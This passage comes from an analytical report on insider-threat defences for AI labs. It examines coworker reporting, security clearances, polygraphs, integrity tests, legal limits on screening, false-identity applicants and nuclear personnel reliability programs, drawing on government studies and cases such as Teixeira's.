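Loyalty is the most obvious reason people don't report their colleagues. The psychologist Theodore Sarbin, who reviewed the literature for PERSEREC, argued that people learn as children not to inform on their friends, and that a government directive is unlikely to undo this. In another poll, four-fifths of the public said they would report a coworker who broke security rules, but about half of those would first ask the person to stop. Asking first is a decent way to treat a careless colleague, but it would also warn a real spy that someone had noticed.

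People also fear what will happen to the colleague they report. Supervisors in the focus groups saw reporting to the security office as all or nothing, because a person who lost a clearance also lost the job. One joked that a report to security was "the death penalty", whereas human resources had a range of lesser responses. At an AI lab, a foreign engineer who was wrongly reported could lose a visa as well as a job.

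The person who reports takes a risk too. In the 1992 survey, two-fifths of those who had reported fraud, waste or abuse said they had suffered retaliation or threats of it. Robert Giacalone, who wrote a second review for PERSEREC, concluded that people are also less likely to report someone they depend on. This could protect a senior researcher who decides which projects get computing time.

Coworkers are also unsure what to report. The Defense Department told them to report "information with potentially serious security significance", but participants didn't know what qualified. Many couldn't see what a colleague's drinking had to do with espionage, and the defense cases partly support them, since few of those insiders had a serious alcohol problem.

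Finally, people doubt that anyone will listen. One supervisor said it took courage to tell an investigator that a woman in another team shouldn't hold a clearance. Officials dismissed the concern, and the woman had a breakdown soon afterwards. The supervisor said she would think two or three times before doing anything like it again.

### Jack Teixeira

Several of these causes were present in the case of Jack Teixeira, a junior airman who maintained computer systems for the Massachusetts Air National Guard's 102nd Intelligence Wing. His job gave him access to top secret networks but no reason to study the intelligence on them. From 2022 until his arrest in April 2023, he shared classified information with people he knew on Discord, an online chat service.

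According to unit memos that prosecutors later filed in court, someone in his unit saw him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022, and his superiors told him to stop. In October they ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence after he asked very specific questions at a briefing. At the end of January 2023, a sergeant again saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job.

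The Air Force inspector general found that some members of the unit and its leadership knew of as many as four such incidents. A smaller group knew more and deliberately withheld details from security officials because they feared the officials would overreact, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure*. The inspector general concluded that the leaks would probably have ended several months sooner if any of them had come forward.

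The unit therefore completed the first two steps but failed at the third. Nobody there seems to have known about Discord, but his colleagues didn't need to, because they had seen him repeat a specific act after a direct order to stop. The security office could have checked what else he had opened.

The Air Force disciplined 15 people, with penalties ranging from removal from a post to formal punishment without a trial, according to WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023). The wing's commander, Colonel Sean Riley, lost his command, and Colonel Enrique Dovalo, who led a group within the wing, faced administrative action over the unit's culture and compliance with rules, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. Teixeira later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

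Punishing people who stay silent gives their successors a reason to speak up. But it also gives someone who has already kept quiet about one incident a strong reason to keep quiet about the next, since a report would reveal the earlier silence.

### Reports that stop inside the organization

Even facts that officials have already recorded often don't reach the people who decide on access. In *Personnel Security Underreporting*, Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019) checked whether events in Defense Department databases had been reported to the clearance system, as the rules required. They looked up each person in that system by Social Security number, then searched for a relevant type of security report from around the time of the event.

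They headline their results as 65% to 99% unreported. The upper end comes from very strict matching, such as counting only reports made in the last month before a discharge. The table uses their most generous test, which accepts any relevant category of report within six months of the event, or up to about two years for criminal investigations:

| Event already on an official record | Number of events | Share with a matching security report |
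|---|---|---|
| Alleged sexual assault | 9,523 | 19% |
| Army criminal investigation | 78,484 | 34% |
| Positive military drug test | 64,918 | 9% |
| Arrest | 687 | 14% |
| Arrest warrant | 118 | 6% |
| Protection order | 182 | 10% |
| Discharge for alcoholism | 2,957 | 19% |
| Discharge for drugs | 20,875 | 35% |
| Discharge for criminal misconduct | 27,368 | 20% |

(The study prints 14.3% for warrants and protection orders as well, but its own counts, 7 of 118 and 19 of 182, give the lower figures shown here.)

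On this test, between 65% and 94% of events had no matching report. Someone in authority already knew about every event, so these figures don't measure how often coworkers keep quiet. The clearest example is the drug tests, where the laboratory sends each positive result to the person's command within six days and the commander must report it. More than nine in ten of these results did not appear in the clearance system within six months. A commander may still have punished or discharged the person, but another unit that later checked the clearance record would have found no entry for the event.

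An AI lab could lose information in the same way if a manager knows about a rule violation, HR knows about a dispute and the security team knows about an odd download, but nobody puts the three together.

### General warnings at OpenAI

Employees can also warn their employer about weak security without accusing anyone. Reuters reported such warnings at OpenAI in November 2026, in a story AsiaOne carried as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter said staff had raised concerns with top leaders and the board, beginning before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

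One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. OpenAI replied that the repository doesn't contain model weights, that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that it invests heavily in protection against insiders. In August 2026, years after the first warnings, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters's sources.

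These employees didn't have to betray a friend or prove anyone's motives, and their warnings reached the people in charge. The obstacle was that tighter access slows everybody's work. Investigating a report about one engineer is much less disruptive, so OpenAI's response to these warnings isn't good evidence of how it would treat such a report. Still, an employee who has watched general warnings lead to little for years may not expect much from a report about a specific person.

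### What organizations have tried

Specific lists of reportable acts are meant to reduce confusion about what to report. Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended a list limited to serious threats, and PERSEREC then developed one in work that included *Reporting of Counterintelligence and Security Indicators by Supervisors and Coworkers*, by Wood, Crawford and Lang. ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, describes the listed behaviors on its *Personnel Security* web page as serious and requiring "little or no speculation". An AI lab's list might include copying weights to an unapproved device, using another person's login, or hiding a change to training data from its reviewer.

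The 1992 survey gives such lists some indirect support, since people reported clear offenses more often than vague ones. But the drug tests suggest that a list isn't enough, because commanders didn't report most positive tests, and few events are clearer than those. For events like these, Dickerhoof and colleagues recommend sending the data to the clearance system automatically, so that nobody has to decide whether to report it.

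Another approach is to offer help first. Jeffrey Carney, a convicted spy, said from prison that he wished someone had told his supervisor he was struggling, and that this might have stopped him for a while. Managers at about a third of the agencies that Wood and Marshall-Mies visited wanted more emphasis on help and early intervention. PERSEREC (2020) built a prototype web guide that matches 18 kinds of concerning behavior, such as conflicts with coworkers, with resources for the supervisor and the employee. Colleagues probably find it easier to ask for help for a friend than to accuse one. But the evidence that offering help prevents espionage is mostly opinion and Carney's own account, and counseling would do little about a planted insider. It could also backfire if employees learn that what they tell a counselor goes to the security office.

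Feedback can show employees that someone is listening. British government guidance described by Professional Security, a trade magazine, recommends several easy ways to report, such as a confidential hotline, email and an online form. It also warns that too little feedback can be harmful, while saying too much about a live case can be a security risk. A lab could at least confirm that someone has read the report and say whom to contact with anything new. A hotline alone seems to achieve little. More than half of the agencies Wood and Marshall-Mies visited had one, but employees rarely if ever used it for security concerns.

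The evidence for protecting people from retaliation is slightly better. The share of federal employees who reported the fraud, waste or abuse they saw rose from 30% in 1983 to 50% in 1992, and Congress passed a law protecting whistleblowers in 1989. Erdreich and colleagues thought the law might explain part of the increase, but agencies were also encouraging staff to point out problems during those years, and there was no comparison group without the law. Confidentiality is also hard to guarantee in a small team, because if only three people were in the room, the suspect can probably guess who made the report.

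In a 2019 study of supervisors, PERSEREC reviewed earlier research and interviewed experts, who recommended clearer policy, training based on realistic scenarios, and better relations between supervisors and security managers. Some also wanted to hold people accountable for failing to report, as personnel reliability programs in nuclear work do. PERSEREC also reviewed British forms that supervisors use to assess their staff, and judged them a good model for people in high-risk jobs but not for everyone with a clearance. The few employees who can copy a frontier model fit the high-risk description. MITRE's *Supervisors as a Security Sensor* describes a similar tool, built around the risks of particular roles. These ideas are reasonable, but they rest on expert advice. Measuring how many more insiders a lab would catch by following them would take a trial in which some teams get the new system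 and others don't.

### Reports on innocent people

A system that makes it easy to report spies can also be used against rivals. One supervisor told Wood and Marshall-Mies that security was "the quickest way to get rid of people", because an ordinary dismissal could take months or years. The supervisor's example was an employee who had pulled a knife in the parking lot, which justified acting quickly. But a manager could also use security to remove someone they simply disliked. The study was intended to increase reporting and did not count malicious reports, so their frequency is unknown.

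Prejudice can distort reports even when nobody intends harm. A colleague may see a phone call in Mandarin or a trip to visit family in Tehran as a warning sign, but think nothing of similar behavior by someone born nearby. A 2024 study of Defense Department records, summarized in PERSEREC's *Selected Reports*, covered 437,162 people going through clearance decisions and 42,962 involved in security incidents. It found weak but statistically significant links between race, ethnicity or gender and outcomes such as delays and unfavorable decisions. The study didn't establish the cause, so it doesn't show that coworkers' reports were responsible.

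Eccentric people are also at risk of being reported, and AI labs employ many of them. Someone who works at night, avoids parties and argues openly that the company is reckless resembles several popular images of a spy. Reporting people for this behavior may mainly stop staff from voicing safety concerns, which a lab needs to hear. Montes responded to questions about her loyalty by keeping her opinions to herself, and innocent critics would probably do the same.

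Simply urging people to report more makes this worse. In the earlier group of 1,000 people with access, two are untrustworthy. Suppose colleagues report 12% of untrustworthy people, as in the chain above, and 1% of innocent ones. The security office then gets about ten reports, each with a 2.3% chance of concerning an untrustworthy person. If a campaign doubles both rates, the office gets about 20 reports, the chance stays at 2.3%, and ten more innocent people come under suspicion. If the lab instead asks only for reports of specific acts, and this cuts reports on innocent people to 0.1% without reducing reports on untrustworthy people, the chance rises to 19%.

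Even then, about four in five reports would concern someone innocent. The security office should therefore check the access logs quietly before it questions anyone or tells a manager, and close the file if it finds an innocent explanation there for what the colleague saw. A quiet check also avoids alerting the suspect when the colleague is right.

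## What screening before access can find

A company can also look for warning signs before it gives anyone access, when nobody has to accuse a friend. The US government screens millions of people this way, and its researchers have measured which sources reveal problems. Their work is rare evidence of what an applicant's colleagues know that the applicant hasn't already admitted.

Screening can't find an intention that a person doesn't have yet. Few of the insiders in the defense study by Jaros and colleagues seem to have taken their jobs in order to steal. For most of the others, screening could at best have found a debt, a trait or a foreign tie that made later trouble more likely.

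### How a US security clearance works

For access to the most sensitive secrets, the process goes roughly like this:

1. A federal agency or an approved contractor offers the applicant a job and sponsors the clearance. Individuals can't start the process themselves, as RAND points out. An AI lab therefore can't use clearances as a general background check and can sponsor only staff who need them for government work.
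2. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Lying on it is a crime.
3. Investigators check fingerprints, criminal records, credit reports and employment records.
4. An investigator interviews the applicant, then supervisors, coworkers, neighbors, any ex-spouse and several references. The applicant names some of the references. The investigator finds others independently, so that the applicant doesn't choose every witness.
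5. An official called an adjudicator weighs the results against 13 guidelines, which cover allegiance, foreign influence, money, alcohol, drugs and other matters. The adjudicator can excuse an old or minor problem. Some agencies also require a polygraph test.
6. Once the person has access, automated checks of criminal, financial and other records continue. This is continuous vetting.

In the spring of 2026, the investigation alone took an average of 82 days for new high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees reform of the system. Most people start work sooner, after a preliminary decision based on the first few checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Defense Counterintelligence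 and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most of the investigations, is trying to speed them up with AI that makes small decisions and passes the results to a human.

### What continuous vetting finds

The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances only every several years, and in between someone could run up debts or get arrested without the security office finding out. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering these reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. By then, continuous vetting covered 78% of the government's vetted workforce. The Performance Accountability Council still rates progress on managing risk as "poor", because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

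The main advantage of automated checks is that they don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. Dickerhoof and colleagues found no matching security report for 86% of the arrests they examined. A system that checks arrest records directly can find many of the arrests missing from security reports.

It is harder to say how much continuous vetting finds. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on the blog of a job board for people with clearances, reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people in the last quarter of 2025. An alert is new if nobody, including the person it concerns, had already reported the matter. At that rate, a lab with 1,000 people under continuous vetting would get about 45 new alerts a year. If two of those people were untrustworthy and each set off one alert, about 4% of the alerts would concern them. Even 4% is optimistic, since most alerts presumably concern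 arrests and debts, and copying model weights would not show up in county court records.

Someone also has to follow up on alerts. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that the number of alerts awaiting a follow-up investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. According to ExecutiveGov, DCSA has had trouble even contacting some of the people flagged by alerts. Figures about the clearance system also deserve some caution, because Congress's auditor, GAO (2025), found that more than 60% of the data it reviewed on the clearance process was unreliable.

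### What coworkers, references and neighbors add

In Carney (1996), in *SSBI Source Yield*, a team of experienced adjudicators went through the files of 1,028 people at four agencies who were being investigated for the first time. All of them had some known problem in their background, such as debt, drug use or foreign ties. In 81% of cases the applicant had disclosed the problem on the questionnaire or in the interview. The table shows how often each source said anything about a problem, and how often it supplied something the applicant had not disclosed:

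| Source | Any information about a problem | Information the applicant had not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ex-spouses | 62% | 12.3% |
| Financial records | 29% | 7.2% |
| Supervisors and coworkers | 24% | 5.6% |
| References found by the investigator | 18% | 4.2% |
| Relatives | 53% | 3.9% |
| Employment records | 14% | 3.8% |
| Local police and court records | 30% | 3.3% |
| References named by the applicant | 15% | 3.2% |
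| Neighbors | 10% | 2.3% |

People at work told investigators more than references or neighbors did, but they added to what the applicant had admitted in only 5.6% of cases. That figure probably overstates what colleagues alone contribute. Everyone in the sample had a known problem, so the rate among all applicants must be lower. Carney also compared each source with the applicant's own disclosures rather than with the records, and a credit report may have revealed some of the debts that colleagues reported.

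Carney's team re-examined 177 security clearance cases in which the main evidence came from a source other than the applicant. In 45 of them, the agency denied the clearance or the applicant resigned. Money, personal conduct and drugs accounted for 40 of those 45 cases, and a security violation accounted for one. Allegiance or foreign influence accounted for none.

*SSBI-PR Source Yield* (Kramer, Crawford and colleagues, 2001), the review of 4,721 reinvestigations mentioned earlier, covered people who already had clearances. Coworkers rarely gave relevant information. According to PERSEREC, fewer than 5% of the reinvestigations led to any action. The questionnaire, the interview with the clearance holder and the credit report together identified 92% to 100% of the cases that led to action, depending on the agency.

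These results suggested that agencies could save money by interviewing references and neighbors only when they had found something in another source. The Defense Department tried this for a year, and Kramer, Crawford and Richmond (2005), in *Implementation of a Two-Phase SSBI-PR at DSS*, tested what it had missed. Investigators reopened a random sample of 391 cases they had closed as clean and interviewed the references and neighbors. They found relevant information in four cases, or 1%. The true share among all such cases is probably between 0.3% and 2.6%.

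The evaluators considered all four discoveries minor. In one case a neighbor thought the person might be behind on some bills, and in another a reference said the person spent a lot of money. Aldrich Ames's colleagues also remarked on his spending. But nearly everyone described this way is probably harmless, so an investigator who hears such a remark has little reason to look further.

The government accepted the argument and changed its rules in December 2004, ending the requirement to interview references and neighbors in reinvestigations that raised no security concern. OPM, the federal personnel office, began offering a shorter reinvestigation in October 2005. Kramer and colleagues estimated that the Defense Department's trial had cut the resources needed for reinvestigations by 22%.

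This is good evidence that references and neighbors rarely add facts to a file that looks clean. It is weaker evidence about colleagues, because investigators still interviewed a coworker or supervisor in every case. The 391 reopened cases therefore didn't test what would happen without those interviews. None of the studies measured what share of spies these interviews expose, and the 391 cases may not have included any spies.

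The low numbers could mean that colleagues know little, or that they hold back some of what they know from an official who can end a friend's career. Either way, an AI lab that interviews an applicant's former coworkers should expect to learn little from most of them. Specific questions, such as whether the applicant ever got into trouble over how they handled data, may yield a little more.

### Polygraphs

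A polygraph records breathing, sweating, pulse and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found 57 studies of adequate quality for its 2003 review, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. In almost all of them, examiners asked about a specific event, such as a staged theft, and the test did much better than chance. Screening is harder because the examiner doesn't know what the person might have done and must ask vague questions about, say, contact with foreigners. The council concluded that the polygraph is almost certainly less accurate in screening.

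To show what this means for rare offenders, the council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It gave the test an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen innocent person 90% of the time. The results depend on how suspicious a reading must be before the person fails:

| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
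|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

In its 2003 report The Polygraph and Lie Detection, the National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. If the test were set to catch eight of the spies, 1,606 people would fail and need to be investigated. Setting it to fail fewer people could reduce that number to 41, but eight spies would pass. The council judged polygraphs too inaccurate to justify relying on them to screen employees, and warned that too much faith in them is dangerous because an agency may relax its other precautions around people who pass. Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes both passed polygraphs while they were spying.

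Defenders of the test reply that it works by making people confess, and they are partly right. In 46 of the 177 cases that Carney's team re-examined, all from the CIA, the polygraph session produced important evidence. Without those cases, the number of people who were denied a clearance or resigned falls from 45 to 25. But confessions depend on the applicant believing that the machine works, and a trained agent is unlikely to believe it. Most private employers also can't legally use polygraphs for screening, as described below.

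### Integrity and psychological tests

Integrity tests are questionnaires that employers use to predict theft and other misconduct. Some ask directly about past dishonesty and attitudes to stealing, while others measure related traits such as self-control. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) combined 665 results and estimated a correlation of 0.41 between test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance. The tests also predicted misconduct, though they were better at predicting a broad category of disruptive behavior than theft alone.

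Much of that evidence came from companies that sell the tests. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, applied stricter standards to the studies they included and got much lower figures. The correlation with job performance was 0.15 overall, but it was 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by other researchers. For misconduct it was 0.32 overall. That figure depended heavily on how researchers measured misconduct:

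| Measure of misconduct | Correlation with test scores |
|---|---|
| Employees' own reports | 0.42 |
| Employers' records | 0.15 |
| Reports by other people | 0.11 |

Ones and colleagues replied that the newer review had left out too many relevant studies, and the publishers also objected. The difference between publishers' results and other researchers' results doesn't prove bias, since the two groups may have studied different jobs or used different methods. Self-reports aren't a neutral measure either, because a person who admits to stealing on the test will probably admit it on a later questionnaire, while a careful liar will deny it both times. A lab worried about careful liars should give more weight to the lower figures.

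A correlation of 0.15 is small for this purpose. If 10% of employees have misconduct on record, it means that those employees score about half a standard deviation worse than everyone else. If untrustworthy insiders scored equally badly and scores followed a bell curve, a test that rejected 10% of trustworthy applicants would reject about 22% of untrustworthy ones. If 0.2% of applicants were untrustworthy, about 0.4% of those rejected would be. These assumptions are generous to the test, because the research is mostly about ordinary misconduct at work and someone coached by an intelligence service can learn which answers look honest.

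Clinical tests of personality have similar problems. In *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, a report for PERSEREC, Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) reviewed the literature and interviewed nine experts to decide whether the Defense Department should test all its applicants. They found evidence linking insider attacks to several traits, including narcissism, callousness, manipulativeness and a tendency toward anger. But most people with these traits never carry out an insider attack. Studies with psychological data on insiders are also rare, and many of them assessed the person after the attack.

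Baweja and colleagues concluded that testing every applicant would be premature, because the tests are expensive to administer well and applicants are likely to misrepresent themselves to get the job. But all nine experts favored testing more people than the department did at the time, starting with those in the riskiest positions. The experts wanted tests with built-in checks for dishonest answers, and Baweja and colleagues recommended testing people again if coworkers or supervisors later raised concerns. At an AI lab, the natural place to start would be the few people who can copy the weights, although several dozen such people would be too few for the lab to tell whether the tests were working.

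### What a private lab may do

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers in the US from asking applicants or employees to take a lie detector test, including a voice-stress test, so they have fewer screening tools than the CIA. The act makes exceptions for some security and drug companies. An employer investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, may also ask an employee to take a polygraph if the employee had access to the property and is reasonably suspected of involvement, but it can't fire the employee just for failing or refusing. The act allows written integrity tests, though a few states restrict them.

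A lab may check criminal records, past jobs, degrees and, in many states, credit. If it hires an outside company to do this, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to tell the applicant and get written permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the lab must give them a copy so they can point out mistakes. Further disclosure rules apply when the outside company interviews friends, neighbors or associates about the applicant's character. Some states, including California, also limit when an employer may ask about criminal history and how it may use the answer.

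The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts psychological tests that count as medical examinations. An employer may give such a test only after making a job offer, and must give it to everyone entering the same kind of job. Giving such a test to a current employee requires a reason related to the job. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that the MMPI, a widely used personality test that can reveal mental illness, was a medical examination.

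The rules that matter most for espionage concern nationality. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and the Immigration and Nationality Act forbids them to discriminate by citizenship when hiring or firing citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents. There are exceptions, such as when a law or government contract requires citizens. Without such a requirement, a lab can't turn down American engineers because they were born in China.

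Labs can screen better by asking every applicant the same questions about outside jobs, payments and obligations to other organizations, and checking the answers, than by rejecting everyone with foreign ties. PERSEREC's research did find that Americans who began spying after 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalized citizens and to have foreign ties. But even if foreign ties raised the chance that someone was untrustworthy from 0.2% to 1%, a lab that rejected everyone with such ties would still hire people like Ames and Hanssen, and it would turn away 99 trustworthy people for each untrustworthy one, in a field that depends on researchers from all over the world.

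European employers generally have less freedom to collect information. Under the EU's data protection law, a company can process criminal records only under official control or where a specific law allows it. Regulators rarely accept an applicant's consent as a sufficient reason to collect data, because someone who needs a job isn't free to refuse. In Britain, employers can request a basic criminal record check for any job, but they must be able to show that the check is necessary and proportionate. British equality law explicitly prohibits discrimination based on nationality, with an exception for proportionate measures to protect national security.

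### Applicants with false identities

Before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors in a filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It also warned that foreign states and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence community to work on internal risk. The company doesn't appear to have said in the filing how many false applicants there were or whether it hired any of them.

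North Korea has used false identities on a large scale. A worker in North Korea, China or Russia applies for a remote job in the name of a real American. An accomplice in the United States receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home, often alongside dozens of others, so that the worker can control it from abroad while appearing to be in America. In June 2025, the Justice Department described one group that used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. Most of these workers seem to want a salary, which helps fund the North Korean government. But prosecutors said one member of the group also took export-controlled files from a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

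An ordinary background check is poor protection against applicants who use stolen identities, because it can show that the named person has a clean record but not that the applicant is that person. KnowBe4, an American security training company, described hiring such an applicant in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (2024). To fill a software engineering job on its internal AI team, it held four video interviews, compared the applicant's face with the photo on the application, and ran a background check on what turned out to be a stolen identity. The photo was a stock picture altered with AI. The new employee began loading malware as soon as the laptop arrived. KnowBe4's security software detected the malware, and staff cut off the laptop within about half an hour, before the company had given the worker access to anything valuable.

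Remote references don't help much either. Google's *DPRK IT Workers Expanding in Scope and Scale* (2025) describes a North Korean worker who ran at least 12 false identities and used some of them to vouch for others. In January 2026, DCSA warned that foreign intelligence services were also systematically using résumés and job offers to steal American technology.

Unlike most of the problems in this section, this one has a fairly cheap remedy. A lab can require every new employee to appear in person with original documents before getting an account or a laptop, and can call past employers on numbers it finds itself. These checks would stop most impostors who have never set foot in the country. They would not stop a planted insider who uses a real name and has the qualifications to match, as Klaus Fuchs did.

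### Hiring through friends

AI research is a small field, and labs can often hire people their staff already know, which may feel safer than hiring strangers. *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2015) examined personnel records from nine large companies in the call center, trucking and technology industries. Referred workers were much less likely to quit than other workers. Referred truck drivers had fewer accidents, and referred workers at technology companies produced more patents. On most other measures of productivity, referred workers were about the same as other workers.

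The study didn't measure theft or loyalty, though fewer accidents might suggest that people refer careful friends. The South African loan experiment described earlier came closer to testing trustworthiness, and found no sign that borrowers could pick out friends who would repay.

People reliably refer others like themselves. Sociologists call the tendency to associate with similar people homophily, and McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook documented it in friendship, marriage, work and other relationships in *Birds of a Feather* (2001). An engineer who refers a friend from graduate school is likely to be referring someone with a similar education and similar opinions about AI. Shared opinions make a person easy to like, but they don't show what the person would do under pressure. They may also add to the risk, because someone trying to recruit insiders can take a story that persuaded one employee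 and try it on like-minded colleagues.

Referrals are more useful for confirming facts. Someone who shared an office with the applicant for two years can confirm that the applicant exists, did the work on the résumé and looks like the person in the interview. The lab should ask how the two know each other, since a friend known only online can't confirm much of this. It should also keep the referrer out of the hiring decision and the background check, because the referrer may be an untrustworthy insider. Friends or relatives recruited some of the spies in Herbig's study.

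## How personnel reliability programs use colleagues as observers

The US government uses personnel reliability programs for jobs where a drunk, exhausted or desperate worker could cause a disaster, such as maintaining nuclear warheads. These programs supplement background checks, which can't show what state someone will be in on a given day years later. A security clearance rests on a judgment that a person will keep secrets. In a reliability program, a manager also decides whether the person is currently fit to do a dangerous task, and can take them off it as soon as there is doubt, without first proving that they did anything wrong.

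Coworkers supply some of the information for that decision. Fear of ending a friend's career can keep people with clearances from reporting one another, so they should find it easier to speak up if they expect the friend to face only a short suspension.

### The US nuclear weapons program

The main rulebook is the Department of Defense's manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended 2022). People in "critical" positions, such as missile crews and the technicians who modify warheads, have access to the weapons and the technical knowledge to misuse them. People in "controlled" positions, such as crane operators and many guards, have access without that knowledge. Clerks and cooks at the same base are not in the program. Commanders must keep the number of positions in the program to the minimum the mission needs.

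Before anyone starts work, an officer called the certifying official judges whether they are reliable. The official goes through their personnel file, interviews them in person and checks their clearance, which normally needs an investigation completed in the past five years. Medical staff read their health records and tell the official about anything that could affect the work. Drug testing is mandatory. If the investigation isn't finished, the official can grant interim certification, but two people with only interim certification may not form a two-person team.

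Observation then continues for as long as the person holds the job. Everyone in the program takes initial and refresher training and must report anything about themselves or others in the program that might affect reliability. The threshold for reporting is low enough that members must tell their commander about a pending divorce, according to a colonel quoted in Whiteman Air Force Base's *AF improves its Personnel Reliability Program*. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked*, the same colonel counted everyone on a nuclear base, including a member's peers, as part of the monitoring.

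When nobody can routinely watch a person at work, the official has to compensate with measures such as extra interviews, drug tests, credit checks or calls to earlier supervisors. An AI lab would have the same problem with engineers who work from home.

If a doubt arises, the official can suspend the person for up to three months, and can extend the suspension in stages to a year. Some events, such as suspected suicidal behavior or an alcohol-related incident, always lead to suspension. The official has to explain the circumstances to the person and their supervisor, but can sometimes act without knowing all the details. For example, a doctor may advise suspending a victim of sexual assault without revealing the assault.

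Decertification is more serious and goes on the person's permanent record. The certifying official has 15 working days to give the person written reasons, and a reviewing official must approve the decision. The service can reinstate someone once the problem is gone. Some grounds are specific, such as selling drugs or losing a clearance, but an official's loss of confidence in the person is also enough. A commander can therefore act on a pattern too vague to prove, but can just as easily act out of dislike or prejudice.

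Decertification is often unrelated to loyalty. Fox News' *Key findings in AP nuclear missile corps probe* describes three airmen who lost their certification for more than a year after making mistakes that damaged a Minuteman 3 missile they were troubleshooting.

### Energy Department sites and civilian plants

The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2018) is a similar scheme for people who work with nuclear explosives or large quantities of bomb-grade material. They must renew their certification every year. A physician and a psychologist assess them, and they take random drug and alcohol tests. Annual training teaches them to recognize unusual behavior or changes in behavior, and they must report any they see in others in the program. A supervisor who has good reason to doubt someone's reliability must take them off the work immediately while officials investigate.

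Civilian nuclear plants rely on what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls behavioral observation. The commission's rules apply to everyone who can enter a plant's protected area without an escort. Workers learn which behavior might signal a danger to the plant and must report any they see in a coworker.

Workers don't always report suspicious behavior, even when they have a duty to. Sharif Mobley carried supplies and did maintenance at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He had unescorted access, though not to the most vital areas. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) recount that he called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules already required workers to report such behavior, but apparently none of the union members did. In 2010 the Yemeni authorities arrested him over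 alleged involvement in al-Qaeda, and he allegedly shot a guard while trying to escape. Bunn and Sagan describe no attempt by him to damage a plant, so a report might not have prevented anything, though his coworkers couldn't have known that at the time.

### Who loses certification, and why

The best public figures on removals come from the Cold War. The physician Herbert Abrams obtained the Defense Department's annual reports and published the totals. These are five of the 16 years in Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*:

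| Year | People in the program | People decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over all 16 years, the reasons were:

| Reason for decertification, 1975–1990 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
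| Court-martial, serious conviction or contempt for the law | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or motivation | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

(Abrams prints a total of 66,503, but both the yearly figures and the reasons add up to 66,133.)

The program mostly removed people who were unfit for the work in ordinary ways. None of these categories is espionage, theft or sabotage, though the convictions may include a few such cases.

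Public counts of yearly removals are scarce after 1990. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) reports that 10,603 people were certified at the end of 2016. Another 36,464 Air Force security personnel came under a separate scheme, so comparing only the 10,603 with earlier totals would overstate how much the program had shrunk.

A high removal rate might mean that colleagues and commanders are good at finding dangerous people, or that they remove many harmless ones. Suppose a program removes 3% of the earlier group of 1,000 people each year, and two of the 1,000 are untrustworthy. The program could have that same 3% rate whether it is bad or good at finding those two. If it removes people without regard to whether they would steal or sabotage, each of the two has a 3% chance of being among the 30 removed. If it finds untrustworthy people perfectly, it removes both of them, along with 28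 trustworthy people.

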